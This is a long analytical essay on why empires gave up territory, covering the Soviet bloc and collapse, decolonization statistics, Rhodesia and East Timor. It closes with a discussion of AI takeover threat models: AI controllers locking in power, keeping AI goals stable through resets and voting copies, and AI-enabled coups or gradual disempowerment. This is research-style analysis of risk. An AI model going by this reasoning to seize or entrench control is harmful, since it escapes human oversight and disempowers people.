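In the first decade after the war, Moscow took reparations, factories and underpriced coal from Eastern Europe. By the 1970s resources seemed to flow the other way. The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous estimated in *Soviet Subsidization of Trade with Eastern Europe* (1983) that the Soviet Union had given its allies about $80 billion between 1960 and 1980, through favorable trade prices rather than in cash, most of it after the oil price rise of 1973. They compared the prices in trade within the bloc with what the same goods would have fetched on the world market.

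To illustrate the method, suppose the Soviet Union sells East Germany 100 barrels of oil at $20 each and takes machines priced at $2,000 in return, so the trade balances. If the world price of oil is $30, the Soviet Union has given up $1,000 on the oil. If Western buyers would pay only $1,200 for the machines, it has also overpaid by $800. The total subsidy is $1,800.

Oil was cheap in the bloc because from 1975 its members set prices by averaging world prices over the previous five years, so their prices lagged when the market rose. Marrese and Vanous thought Moscow sold it cheaply in exchange for bases, a buffer against NATO and political loyalty. East Germany, which had a large Soviet garrison, did especially well, and Romania, which often defied Moscow, did badly.

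Other economists disputed nearly every step. Paul Marer thought they had marked down East European machinery too heavily. In the example, if the machines were worth $1,800 in the West, the subsidy would fall by a third, to $1,200. Franklyn Holzman compared the bloc to a customs union, whose members trade with one another at prices they would not get elsewhere, so a loss measured against world prices need not be a subsidy. East European countries might also have done better trading with the West, in which case both sides were losing. Josef Brada argued that differences in the countries' resources could explain who gained, even if the Soviet Union was not paying for loyalty.

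The subsidies also explain the timing poorly. World oil prices collapsed in 1986, but bloc prices were set by the five-year average and so stayed above the market. By the time Moscow let Eastern Europe go, the region was subsidizing Moscow, at least on oil.

In *The Empire Strikes Back* (1985), the political scientist Valerie Bunce argued more broadly that Moscow had put governments in power that depended on it and had little support at home. To keep their people quiet, these governments held down food prices and promised steadily better living standards, and when they couldn't pay for this they turned to Moscow for oil and credit. Their weakness gave them bargaining power, because their collapse would have hurt the Soviet Union more than the aid did. Bunce's argument resembles Robinson's theory of collaborators, except that these intermediaries stayed loyal and became too expensive.

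Bunce's argument, which does not depend on the price of oil, explains why Eastern Europe was worth less to Moscow than it had been in 1956. But Soviet leaders could have cut the aid and kept the garrisons. Explaining why they also gave up the region's governments requires looking at how their view of the bloc's purpose had changed.

### How Moscow came not to use force in 1989

The Politburo is not known to have voted to let Eastern Europe go. Gorbachev ruled out force in stages, mostly before he faced a decision about using it. In January 1987 he told the Politburo that Moscow had already accepted the Church, private farms and political pluralism in Poland. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every country had the right to choose its own system, without exception, and promised to bring 50,000 troops home from Eastern Europe. Early in 1989 Soviet advisers prepared papers on what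 might happen if the ruling parties lost control, and several warned that intervention would wreck both relations with the West and reform at home.

Events in 1989 tested the promise. On June 4 Solidarity won nearly every seat it could contest in a partly free election in Poland. In July Gorbachev told the Council of Europe that force was inadmissible even within an alliance. In August Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called for joint action to stop Solidarity from forming a government, and Moscow declined. In September Hungary let East Germans cross its border to the West. The more than 300,000 Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks through the mass demonstrations of October. On November 9 the East German government opened the Berlin Wall without asking Moscow. At Christmas, during the fighting in Romania, the American secretary of state, James Baker, hinted that Washington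 would not object if the Soviet Union intervened, but Soviet diplomats rejected the idea.

Gorbachev had expected reformed communist parties to stay in power and remain friendly. He might have been more cautious if he had known they wouldn't, but he didn't turn back when he saw what was happening. An invasion would have ended the arms agreements and the hope of Western credit, and he no longer thought the Soviet Union needed a belt of obedient governments to be safe. The consequences of leaving, which had frightened Khrushchev in 1956, were now less serious than those of using force.

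### Three crackdowns inside the union

Gorbachev did not intend to give up the Soviet republics, and he did allow some force there. On April 9, 1989, soldiers in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, used sharpened shovels and gas against a crowd of demonstrators. About twenty people died, most of them women. A commission of the new Soviet parliament blamed the army, and officers became wary of such missions without written orders.

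In January 1990 mobs in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, killed dozens of Armenians. Troops entered the city a week later and killed more than 130 people. By then the mob violence had largely subsided, and a nationalist movement was close to taking power. The local Communist Party recovered control and kept it until the Soviet Union ended, so repression could still work, at least for a while.

Lithuania had declared independence in March 1990. On January 13, 1991, Soviet forces stormed the television tower in its capital, Vilnius, and fourteen civilians died. Thousands of people stood guard around the parliament, and the troops did not attack it. Gorbachev denied having ordered the assault, and nobody has shown who did. Whatever his role, he did not follow it up with another. Within a day of the assault, Boris Yeltsin, who led the Russian republic, flew to Estonia, recognized the Baltic republics'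 sovereignty and urged soldiers from Russia not to fire on civilians.

### Why Russia helped to end the union

Unlike France, Russia more or less seceded from its own empire. It had about half the Soviet population and three-quarters of the territory, but until 1990 it had no Communist Party of its own, because the Soviet institutions in Moscow were supposed to serve it. Many Russians felt they got little from the arrangement. Their republic supplied the others with oil and gas far below world prices, and the other republics blamed Russians for Soviet rule. In 1989 the nationalist writer Valentin Rasputin asked in parliament, half ironically, whether Russia itself should leave the union.

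Yeltsin used this resentment to take power. Gorbachev had pushed him out of the leadership in 1987 and controlled the Soviet government, so Yeltsin needed a different government to lead. In March 1990 Russia held competitive elections to its own parliament, which chose him as chairman in May. On June 12 the parliament voted 907 to 13 to declare that Russian laws took precedence over Soviet ones. Communists and democrats both voted for this because they wanted more power for the republic. Other republics made similar declarations. In 1991 Russia also withheld tax revenue from the Soviet government, which had to print money to pay its bills.

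Russian voters apparently wanted to keep the union and also to have a Russian leader strong enough to defy it. In a referendum in March 1991, 71 percent of those voting in Russia chose to preserve the union in a renewed form. On the same day, about as many approved a new Russian presidency, which Yeltsin won in June.

On August 19, the day before several republics were to sign a looser union treaty, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials detained Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Yeltsin defied them from the Russian parliament building. The special forces were reluctant to storm it, three young men died in the streets, and the coup collapsed on August 21. The failed coup destroyed what authority the Soviet government had left. Ukraine declared independence on August 24, and on December 1 more than 90 percent of its voters confirmed the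 decision.

Yeltsin had said he would not join a union without Ukraine. A week after the vote, he met the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus at a hunting lodge in the Belovezh forest. They declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and founded a loose Commonwealth of Independent States. Yeltsin's advisers wanted to start market reforms in Russia without waiting for the other republics. The agreement also left Gorbachev with no country to govern. The Russian parliament ratified it by 188 votes to 6, and Gorbachev resigned on December 25. Russia took over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council and eventually all the Soviet nuclear weapons.

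### Money, nationalism and belief

Money was a minor reason for leaving Afghanistan. It mattered more in Eastern Europe, where Moscow wanted Western loans, and most of all in 1991, when the state was running out of foreign currency. But the breakup itself caused much of that last crisis, because republics were keeping taxes and goods they had once sent to Moscow. The Soviet economy was stagnant in 1985, but a leader who changed nothing could probably have kept the state going for years.

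Nationalist protest explains more about the republics. The political scientist Mark Beissinger collected data on more than 6,000 demonstrations for *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002). He argues that success in one republic encouraged people in others, so independence went from unthinkable to almost inevitable in about three years. In August 1989 as many as two million people formed a human chain across Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. But in Central Asia there was little pressure to leave, and independence came mainly because the central government had collapsed. Protesters in 1975 would have gone to prison, and nearly all these protests came after Gorbachev had relaxed censorship and released political prisoners.

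Some scholars trace the collapse to the Afghan war. Reuveny and Prakash argue in *The Afghanistan war and the breakdown of the Soviet Union* that it discredited the army and encouraged the non-Russian republics to seek independence, and Ro'i also considers it a major factor. The war surely hurt the army's prestige, but the Baltic movements talked mostly about Stalin's annexation of their countries in 1940, and the officers who hesitated in 1991 still remembered the inquiry into Tbilisi.

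The remaining explanation is that Soviet leaders stopped believing in what they were defending, and the economist Bryan Caplan says much the same of party members in general. The private records support a narrower version. Gorbachev still called himself a socialist, but he stopped believing that the West would attack a weaker Soviet Union and that killing people was an acceptable way to keep socialism in power. The first change made Eastern Europe less valuable to him, and the second made him more reluctant to use repression, though Baku shows that he wasn't consistent about it.

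### Whether another leader would have done the same

Another leader would probably also have left Afghanistan, though perhaps later. By November 1986 nobody in the Politburo was arguing for staying, not even Andrei Gromyko, who had helped decide on the invasion. Some of Andropov's associates later said that he had been ready to withdraw under a UN settlement, on better terms than Gorbachev got. Historians used to think that conservatives had held Gorbachev back. Kalinovsky describes a newer view, from the historian Vladislav Zubok, that Gorbachev resisted both liberals and conservatives who wanted a quicker exit. The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky went further, writing in the Bukovsky Archive's *Reform?* that secret documents bore no resemblance to the "myth" of a bold reformer. Bukovsky's argument has some merit for Afghanistan in 1985 and 1986, but it doesn't apply to 1989.

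Eastern Europe is less certain. Andropov's reluctance over Poland suggests that any leader would have tried hard to avoid an invasion. But another general secretary could have pressed the local rulers to impose martial law, as Moscow had pressed Jaruzelski, and East Germany's leaders might well have obeyed. On the day Poland voted in June 1989, China's leaders were using the army to clear protesters from the center of Beijing. They too ruled a communist country with economic troubles and a restless public, and they stayed in power.

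Who led the Soviet Union probably decided the outcome in the republics. Without the free elections Gorbachev allowed in 1989 and 1990, Yeltsin would have had no parliament to lead and Lithuania's nationalists could not have voted for independence. The men who detained Gorbachev in August 1991 had seen the same accounts he had. They wanted to save the union by force, but by then Russia had an elected president whom soldiers could obey instead.

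## What comparisons across many cases show

Britain, France, Portugal and the Soviet Union all eventually left, so they are a poor test of why rulers leave. In 1947 Britain was short of money, was losing control of its Indian officials and had a prime minister who favored Indian self-government. Spruyt (1997) points out in *The End of Empires* that a few cases with the same outcome can't show which of several causes mattered most. A better test would include rulers who stayed, and cases where one cause was present without the others.

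Studying only the wars that ended in withdrawal can mislead. Suppose there were 90 colonial wars, of which 60 caused a serious quarrel in the ruling country and 30 didn't, and a third of each group ended in withdrawal. A historian who studied only the 30 withdrawals would find a quarrel in 20 of them and might well conclude that quarrels end empires, even though withdrawal was equally likely without one.

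The date of the study matters too. A study done in 1973 would have counted Portugal as a dictatorship that could hold on to its colonies. Some researchers deal with this by treating each territory in each year as a separate observation and asking what raised the chance of independence.

Larger samples also reveal causes that are often hard to see in the four empires alone. *Introduction for Rethinking the End of Empire* lists several from studies by Philip Roeder, Andreas Wimmer and Bridget Coggins, including nationalist mobilization, the wishes of powerful states and whether a territory already had legal autonomy. Autonomy seems to have mattered a great deal in 1991. All fifteen Soviet republics became independent, while none of the lower-ranking autonomous republics inside Russia did, although Chechnya fought two wars over it.

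### Which rulers let go without a war

*Letting go without a fight* (Goldsmith and He, 2008) compared imperial states and their colonies between 1900 and 1994 to see which went to war on the way to independence. In the statistical analysis, democratic empires were significantly less likely to fight, and the colony's political system made no significant difference. Empires in decline were also less likely to fight, which fits Britain in 1947.

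The effect of democracy seemed to come mainly from institutional limits on the executive, and less from mass politics and political competition. This fits poorly with Merom's account, which gives the public a central part, though he was explaining how wars end and this finding is about whether they start. *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* suggests another reason why democracies might differ. If a state holds that authority comes from the people, its colonial subjects can claim to be a people too, and colonial legislatures give them a place to make the claim.

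The main weakness of Goldsmith and He's comparison is that colonies of the same empire are not independent pieces of evidence. Fourteen French-ruled territories in Africa became independent in 1960, largely because of one change of policy in Paris. Statistical methods can only partly correct for this because there were so few empires. France was also a democracy when it fought in Indochina and Algeria, so democracy at most reduces the risk of such wars.

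Spruyt (2005) argues in *Ending Empire* that where power in the ruling country is fragmented, hard-liners have more chances to veto concessions, so violent conflict is more likely. He tries to explain in this way why some governments could give up territory more easily than others, comparing Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and the Soviet Union. He then applies the same argument to the Arab-Israeli conflict.

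A withdrawal becomes less likely as more bodies have to approve it. If each body decides independently and has an 80 percent chance of approving, a withdrawal that needs one body's approval goes ahead 80 percent of the time. One that needs the approval of five bodies goes ahead only 33 percent of the time, so a country may stay even when most of the people in power want to leave.

France is probably the best evidence for this theory, because its constitution changed during the war in Algeria. Before 1958 a few dozen deputies could bring down a government that talked of negotiating. De Gaulle's constitution took most of that power away from them, and France left, though that took another four years.

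Portugal is harder to explain this way. Salazar's regime was one of the least fragmented in Spruyt's comparison, yet it fought to keep its colonies for longer than France fought in Algeria. One could count the army and the regime's business supporters as having a veto, but then the number of vetoes depends on whom the historian considers important, and with only a handful of cases that judgment can decide the result. Concentrated power also makes a ruler freer to leave a colony, but it doesn't make him want to.

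Goldsmith and He find that limits on the government prevent colonial wars, while Spruyt's theory implies that such limits can cause or prolong them. Both could be right, depending on whether the war has started. A parliament that has to approve an expedition may stop it from setting out. Once the army is in the field, it stays there unless people can agree on something else, so the same power to block decisions then prolongs the war.

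### Whether democracies do worse against insurgents

Merom's three main cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. All three were democracies and all three failed, so they can't show that a dictatorship would have done better. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, makes this criticism of most earlier research. Another problem with that research is that democracies usually fight insurgents as foreign occupiers, in wars they chose, while most dictatorships face rebels at home. An occupier can withdraw, so democracies might lose more often even if elections had no effect.

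Lyall collected data on insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and used matching, which roughly means comparing a democracy occupying a distant country with a dictatorship doing the same, rather than with a dictatorship fighting rebels in its own provinces. In these comparisons, democracy had no detectable relationship with defeat or the length of the war.

Matching can correct only for measured differences, and it can't account for wars that never happened. *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* finds that insurgencies are less likely to break out under institutions associated with providing public goods. If good government prevents the weaker rebellions, the ones a democracy still has to fight may be unusually hard to defeat, and its record would make it look less capable than it is.

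Even so, Lyall's result seriously weakens the claim that dictatorships have a general advantage. An article in War on the Rocks describes their record as "almost as good as that of democracies". According to the same article, Russia has faced more than twenty insurgencies in the last century and suppressed the vast majority. Most of those were on land that Moscow considered its own, so dictatorships' average record may be a poor guide to colonies, where a ruler can leave and keep its own state.

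### Whether unequal stakes explain who wins

Mack starts from the fact that a strong power fighting a weak one has less at stake. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that this can't explain why the strong side wins some of these wars and loses others, or why some end in months and others last for years. If a gap in power creates a gap in stakes, then nearly all such wars have unequal stakes, including the many that the strong side wins.

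He also doubts that power is a good guide to stakes. Before the Boer War, British leaders came to see a distant quarrel as a matter of survival. They reasoned that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape, and the Cape on controlling two small republics inland.

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies match. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one uses guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians to break the enemy's will. When both sides use the same kind, the stronger side can use its full advantage and the war should be short. When they use opposite kinds, as when a conventional army chases guerrillas, the weaker side can avoid most of that advantage and prolong the war.

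He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998 in a standard database. He included a war only if the strong side's population multiplied by its armed forces was at least five times the weak side's, even after he halved the strong side's total to allow for its other commitments. The strong side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and these wars lasted 2.7 years on average. The weak side won 63 percent of the others, which lasted 4.9 years on average.

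These figures don't explain the long-term trend as well as he suggests. Over the whole period to 2003, the strong side won 71.5 percent of about 200 wars, according to Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title, but its success rate fell steeply. The last column below shows how often the strong side would have won if only the mix of strategies had changed, calculated by applying the article's two success rates to the share of opposite-approach wars in each period.

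| Period | Opposite-approach wars | Strong side won | Strong side's expected wins from strategy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 6% | 88% | 74% |
| 1850–99 | 10% | 80% | 72% |
| 1900–49 | 16% | 65% | 70% |
| 1950–99 | 22% | 49% | 67% |

The comparison is rough because the article and the book cover slightly different sets of wars. But the change in strategies accounts for about 6 or 7 percentage points of the 39-point fall. Most of the fall must have come from something else, such as nationalism, better weapons for insurgents or the loss of imperial resolve.

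The sample of opposite-approach wars is also small, about 22 in two centuries, judging by the percentages. Arreguín-Toft already knew who had won when he judged which approach each side mainly used. He put Vietnam in this group because he thought guerrilla fighting had decided the war, though American forces also fought large battles there and bombed the North for years. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, which makes its recent record look somewhat worse.

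Mack has a good reply to the original objection. A strong power can quit a war when its stakes are low, but whether it does depends on how long the insurgents survive and how much of the burden falls on people at home, both of which vary a lot from war to war. Most nineteenth-century colonial wars ended before people in London or Paris had much reason to complain.

Arreguín-Toft accepts much of this. He agrees that domestic politics drove the United States out of Vietnam, and in his theory delay matters because it gives domestic opposition time to grow. The two theories therefore fit together fairly well, since strategy explains why a war drags on and Mack's theory explains what happens in the metropole when it does. But the reply makes Mack's theory less useful for prediction, because anyone using it would need to say in advance how long a war must last, and how great the losses must be,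 before the government gives in.

*Great Powers, Small Wars* finds support for the resolve view in two databases of international conflicts. Its case studies are less useful, because they compare Britain's many colonial wars after 1945, when it was in decline, with one American war in Iraq, when the United States was near the height of its power.

### What a draft does to support for war

Experiments can show how voters think about a war, at least a hypothetical one, while databases can't. For *Drafting Support for War* (2011), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky asked Americans about a possible conflict and varied whether the army would rely on conscripts. Support was lower with a draft, and the result held when they repeated the experiment in different settings. Self-interest drove the effect, as Merom would expect.

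The Vietnam draft lottery provides a test in which the risk was real. In December 1969 the government drew birthdays at random to decide who would be drafted first. *Caught in the Draft* (2011), by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, compared the later opinions of men from the high school class of 1965 whose birthdays came up early or late. The men at greater risk became more opposed to the war and more likely to vote Democratic. Because chance alone separated the two groups, this is much stronger evidence than the timing of campus protests. However, it comes from a few hundred men, most of whom had been on their way to college.

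Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen (2016) asked Americans about defending South Korea and found that a draft reduced support among Democrats but not Republicans. Democrats objected less if the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally between rich and poor.

None of these studies measures whether a government changes its policy. French people told pollsters in April 1956 that they opposed sending most conscripts to Algeria, and the government sent them anyway.

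### Replacing soldiers with machines

If a draft makes voters less willing to fight, they should become more willing when machines replace soldiers. Caverley argues that this is a moral hazard, because the typical voter tolerates a long war when richer taxpayers are paying for the machines. Caverley therefore expects democracies to keep buying machines for small wars even when foot soldiers who know the local population would do better.

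Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) and found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. They argue that troops who travel in vehicles learn less about the people around them and can't tell insurgents from everyone else. This is only a correlation, and armies may bring more vehicles to wars that are already going badly. But if the explanation is right, machines reduce both the chance of victory and the pressure to leave, which would tend to produce long, unsuccessful wars.

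Experiments on drones mostly support the part about voters. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) that drones can make Americans more willing to use force, though the effect depended on the mission's circumstances.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, are less popular. But in survey experiments Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were much more willing to use them if the weapons would protect American troops. In a 2024 experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that opposition depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. If that is the main objection, opposition will weaken as the technology improves.

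In all these experiments, people judged a single decision, usually whether to approve a strike or a type of weapon, so the results don't show whether they would still approve after ten years. The United States fought in Afghanistan for almost twenty years with professional soldiers and heavy use of aircraft and drones, and about 2,400 American military personnel died. Voters will evidently put up with a long war if it touches few of them, though this one still ended in withdrawal.

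### Rhodesia: when the settlers govern

Rhodesia's white government held out for fourteen years after declaring independence from Britain in 1965. No government overseas could decide to give up power on its behalf. The settlers both voted and fought, but they were never more than about 5 percent of the population and also relied on black soldiers and police.

Rhodesia did well at first. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique helped Rhodesia evade them, and guerrilla attacks were sporadic until the end of 1972. Portugal's exit from Mozambique then did more damage to Rhodesia than anything that had happened inside the country. After Portugal's officers overthrew their government, Mozambique became independent in 1975 under Frelimo, which let Robert Mugabe's guerrillas operate along a border of more than 1,000 kilometers.

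South Africa was now Rhodesia's only friendly neighbor, and its prime minister, John Vorster, wanted a moderate black government there before a radical one took power. In 1976 South Africa held up Rhodesian trade and restricted supplies of fuel and ammunition. Rhodesia's prime minister, Ian Smith, had recently said that majority rule would not come in a thousand years, but that September, under pressure from Vorster and Henry Kissinger, he publicly agreed to it within two years.

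The war was also exhausting the settlers. The army repeatedly called up white men, including men in their forties and fifties, taking them from their farms and businesses. The settlers had no distant government that could decide to give up, but individual families could, and many were able to move to South Africa or Britain. In 1978 about 13,700 more whites left than arrived, roughly one in twenty of the white population.

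Smith tried to keep white influence by sharing power with Bishop Abel Muzorewa, who became prime minister after an election in 1979. No foreign government recognized the result, the sanctions stayed and the war got worse. The two sides agreed on new elections at a conference in London that autumn. Zambia and Mozambique, which Rhodesian raids had badly damaged, pressed the guerrilla leaders to accept. The settlement reserved 20 of 100 parliamentary seats for whites for at least seven years and protected most farmland from seizure for ten. Mugabe won the election in February 1980.

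The Rhodesian army had not lost, but it could no longer protect much of the countryside. Resistance had made the country steadily harder to govern, and South African pressure largely decided when Smith gave way. The guarantees on land then made the final step less frightening. It seems that a settler regime can survive after the colonial power loses patience with it, yet still depend on another country's support.

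### East Timor: the same ruler, a different president

Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, days after the territory had declared independence from Portugal. General Suharto's government controlled the press and faced no real elections, so it could fight with extreme brutality while few Indonesians heard about it. East Timor's truth commission later estimated that killing, hunger and illness caused at least 102,800 deaths during the conflict. The territory had about 650,000 people when the conflict began.

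By 1979 the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the organized resistance in East Timor. By the 1990s the guerrillas had only a few hundred armed fighters and could not have driven Indonesia out. But civilian resistance continued in the towns, and in November 1991 a foreign cameraman filmed soldiers shooting at mourners in the Santa Cruz cemetery in Dili. The footage made East Timor much harder for Indonesia's Western allies to ignore, though Indonesia stayed for another eight years.

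The change came in Jakarta, where Suharto resigned in May 1998 after the Asian financial crisis wrecked the economy. His successor, B. J. Habibie, needed foreign loans and was much less attached to East Timor than the army was. Australia's prime minister, John Howard, suggested autonomy first and a vote on the territory's future years later, with New Caledonia as a model. Habibie disliked the comparison with a French colony and saw no reason to keep subsidizing East Timor if it was going to leave anyway, so in January 1999 he offered it a quick choice between autonomy and independence.

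On August 30, 78.5 percent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia, in effect choosing independence. Militias that the army had armed then killed more than a thousand people, burned much of the territory and drove some 250,000 into Indonesian West Timor. The United States cut military ties, and international lenders threatened to withhold money. Within two weeks of the result, Habibie accepted an Australian-led peacekeeping force. Habibie, a new president in an economic crisis, had decided to hold the vote, and foreign pressure made the army accept the result.

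Economic collapse and a new leader are not always enough to end an occupation, though a researcher who studied only East Timor might conclude that they are. Indonesia also faced an independence movement in Papua, on the western half of New Guinea, during the same crisis and under the same president. Habibie never offered Papua a vote, and Indonesia still rules it. Papua had one of the world's largest gold and copper mines. Unlike East Timor, it had been part of the Dutch East Indies, so most Indonesians thought it belonged to their country by right. The United Nations had never accepted the annexation of East Timor, but it went along with Papua's in 1969, after about a thousand selected Papuans agreed under heavy pressure to join Indonesia.

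## The view that AI controllers would have no home country to lose heart

Indonesia could leave East Timor and continue as a country, and Britain, France and Portugal could do the same in Africa, because their governments and most of the people who kept those governments in office lived elsewhere. An AI controller, meaning an AI system or group of AI systems that holds effective power over people, might have no separate home country. If so, it would have no voters, conscripts or rival ministries to lose patience, and decolonization would be a poor guide to how its rule might end.

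### Whether colonial conquest was final

Most comparisons between colonialism and AI takeover are about how empires begin. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats the conquests of Mexico and Peru as suggestive precedents, but not as proof of anything about AI.

In an online exchange, one writer argued that an AI could take over the world without perfect control over its subordinates. European kings had only loose control over governors who were months away by ship, but for the conquered peoples it was still "game over". The other writer replied that colonialism has had lasting effects, but that "game over" doesn't describe the position of colonized peoples today, and so can't have been true earlier either.

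The first writer replied that "game over" meant a large loss of influence, whether or not it lasted. If some event will make people ten times less able to improve the world, they should try to finish their plans before it happens, even if whoever takes their influence later loses it too. The writer also argued that AI values will probably differ from ours more than the colonizers' values differed from those of the colonized. Things went badly for the Aztecs, but not as badly as they could have, because their conquerors were at least human.

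The first reply is sensible advice about planning, but accepting it means giving up the claim that AI rule would be permanent, which Carlsmith's argument for existential catastrophe needs. The second reply is stronger. Colonized people often won concessions by appealing to principles their rulers already claimed to hold, as the West African railway workers did when they demanded the same treatment as French citizens. An AI that shared none of those principles would have no reason to find such a demand awkward. But how far AI values will differ from human ones is unsettled, since today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

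The second writer is right about India and Algeria but not about every colony. In Australia and most of North America, settlers came to outnumber the original inhabitants and took nearly all the land, and governments that grew out of those settlements still rule there. Native Americans and Aboriginal Australians have regained rights and some territory, but nobody expects the rest of the population to leave. Colonial conquest turned out to be more or less permanent where the conquerors came to live and no longer needed the people they had conquered.

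### Why past states were unstable

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed case that AI could make power last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in means reaching a state of affairs that is then very unlikely to change for a very long time. The paper argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but it says much less about whether anyone would want to.

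That is an extremely demanding standard. France held Algeria for 132 years. A ruler with a constant 1 percent chance of losing power each year would last a century on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. Even a very rare cause of collapse would eventually end the institution, so removing the most common causes isn't enough.

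Finnveden and his coauthors discuss four past sources of instability in sovereign states. The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading it. Japan had almost stopped using guns, but it began to rearm when an American fleet arrived in 1853. If a single government ruled the whole world, there would be no outsiders, except possibly alien civilizations.

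The second is aging and death. Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Gorbachev came to power after three elderly leaders died in less than two and a half years. But Caetano replaced an ailing Salazar and went on fighting, and researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without aging, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Whatever the size of the effect, AI systems don't age, and an institution could keep copies in so many places that no accident or assassin could destroy them all.

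New technology and new ways of organizing society can change values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people or AIs had invented everything important. They might stop much earlier if one group were so dominant that no invention could help a weak rival overtake it.

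The last source is internal rebellion. Sometimes a government's own supporters turn on it or stand aside, as most of the Portuguese army did in April 1974. AI soldiers and officials that shared the institution's goal would have no reason to do either. Rebels can also defeat a government whose supporters stay loyal, but only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched. An institution that could make as many loyal AI systems as it liked would far outnumber the rebels.

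This list covers how states fall or change, so it leaves out withdrawal from a colony. Britain survived the loss of India, and de Gaulle's government was firmly in power when it gave up Algeria. The closest point in *AGI and Lock-in* is another of Caplan's, that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare it with.

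The omission matters because the argument defines a "dominant institution" as one that has unchallenged military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and will try to keep its power for as long as possible. The third condition assumes unfailing resolve, and the question is then whether anything could overthrow an institution that has it. Colonial governments mostly don't meet that condition, since they could have kept fighting for longer and chose not to. For the comparison with empires, the argument needs to show that an AI controller wouldn't make the same choice.

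### Whether an AI's goals would stay the same

Whether AI controllers could themselves lose heart depends partly on whether their goals could change. Finnveden and his coauthors think it is solidly established that digital systems can store a goal without errors and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that AI systems acting on a goal would keep it. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed in with everything else people know, so learning something new can change what people want. If AI minds work in a similar way, experience might occasionally change their goals too.

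They suggest several precautions. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. Copies that had learned less could supervise copies that had learned more. For important decisions, it could start many fresh copies, brief each one differently and take a majority vote.

Voting works well against random changes. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of judging wrongly, independently of the others. A majority of 11 copies will then be wrong only about once in 3,400 votes. But if one persuasive argument affects every copy in the same way, they will err together, and the risk of a wrong vote is still 10 percent. Briefing the copies differently helps only if the argument's effect depends on how they hear it.

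An institution very afraid of changing its mind could go further and ban the study of philosophy, or halt technological progress to avoid unfamiliar problems. Finnveden and his coauthors are especially confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because complete stagnation would allow it. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. But they concede that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift, and that some situations are too hard to simulate in a test.

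These precautions assume that someone already knows how to give AI systems a goal and check that they have it. *AGI and Lock-in* explicitly leaves out whether stable institutions would be possible after a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend. Such a controller would exist because people had failed to solve this problem, and it would need to solve the same problem for its own successors. It might well succeed, since it would be more capable than its makers. Still, the argument applies most directly to institutions that people design, and only by extension to an AI that has seized power.

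### Rulers who no longer need people

The argument that AI would replace human supporters doesn't depend on perfectly stable goals. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies it to people who rule through AI, rather than to AI controllers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have little effect, and the new ruler could also replace the humans who had supported the coup.

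This would remove several of the pressures that ended colonial rule. The rebel French generals of 1961 lost most of their army when conscripts refused to follow them, and Britain left India partly because it could no longer count on Indian police and soldiers. The local collaborators in Ronald Robinson's theory would also lose their bargaining power. In the invented colony described earlier, replacing a fifth of the local staff with Europeans wiped out the profit, but replacing that fifth with AI systems at half a local wage would cut the wage bill from 11,400 to 10,420, so a boycott by those workers would save the ruler money.

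However, AI soldiers might not obey every order. *AI-Enabled Coups* expects strong pressure to make military systems follow the law, and recommends that no one person be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup. A robot that refused illegal orders could obstruct a would-be dictator much as the conscripts obstructed the generals. Even a human ruler with a perfectly loyal robot army could grow old, or decide, as Habibie did, that a territory wasn't worth keeping, and no officers would be able to object.

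People could also lose their influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how a government could slowly hand administration, security and the courts to AI because AI does the work better. Citizens might find the decisions too complex to understand or challenge without help from more AI. The government would also have less reason to listen to them, because it would no longer need them to carry out its main functions. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens.

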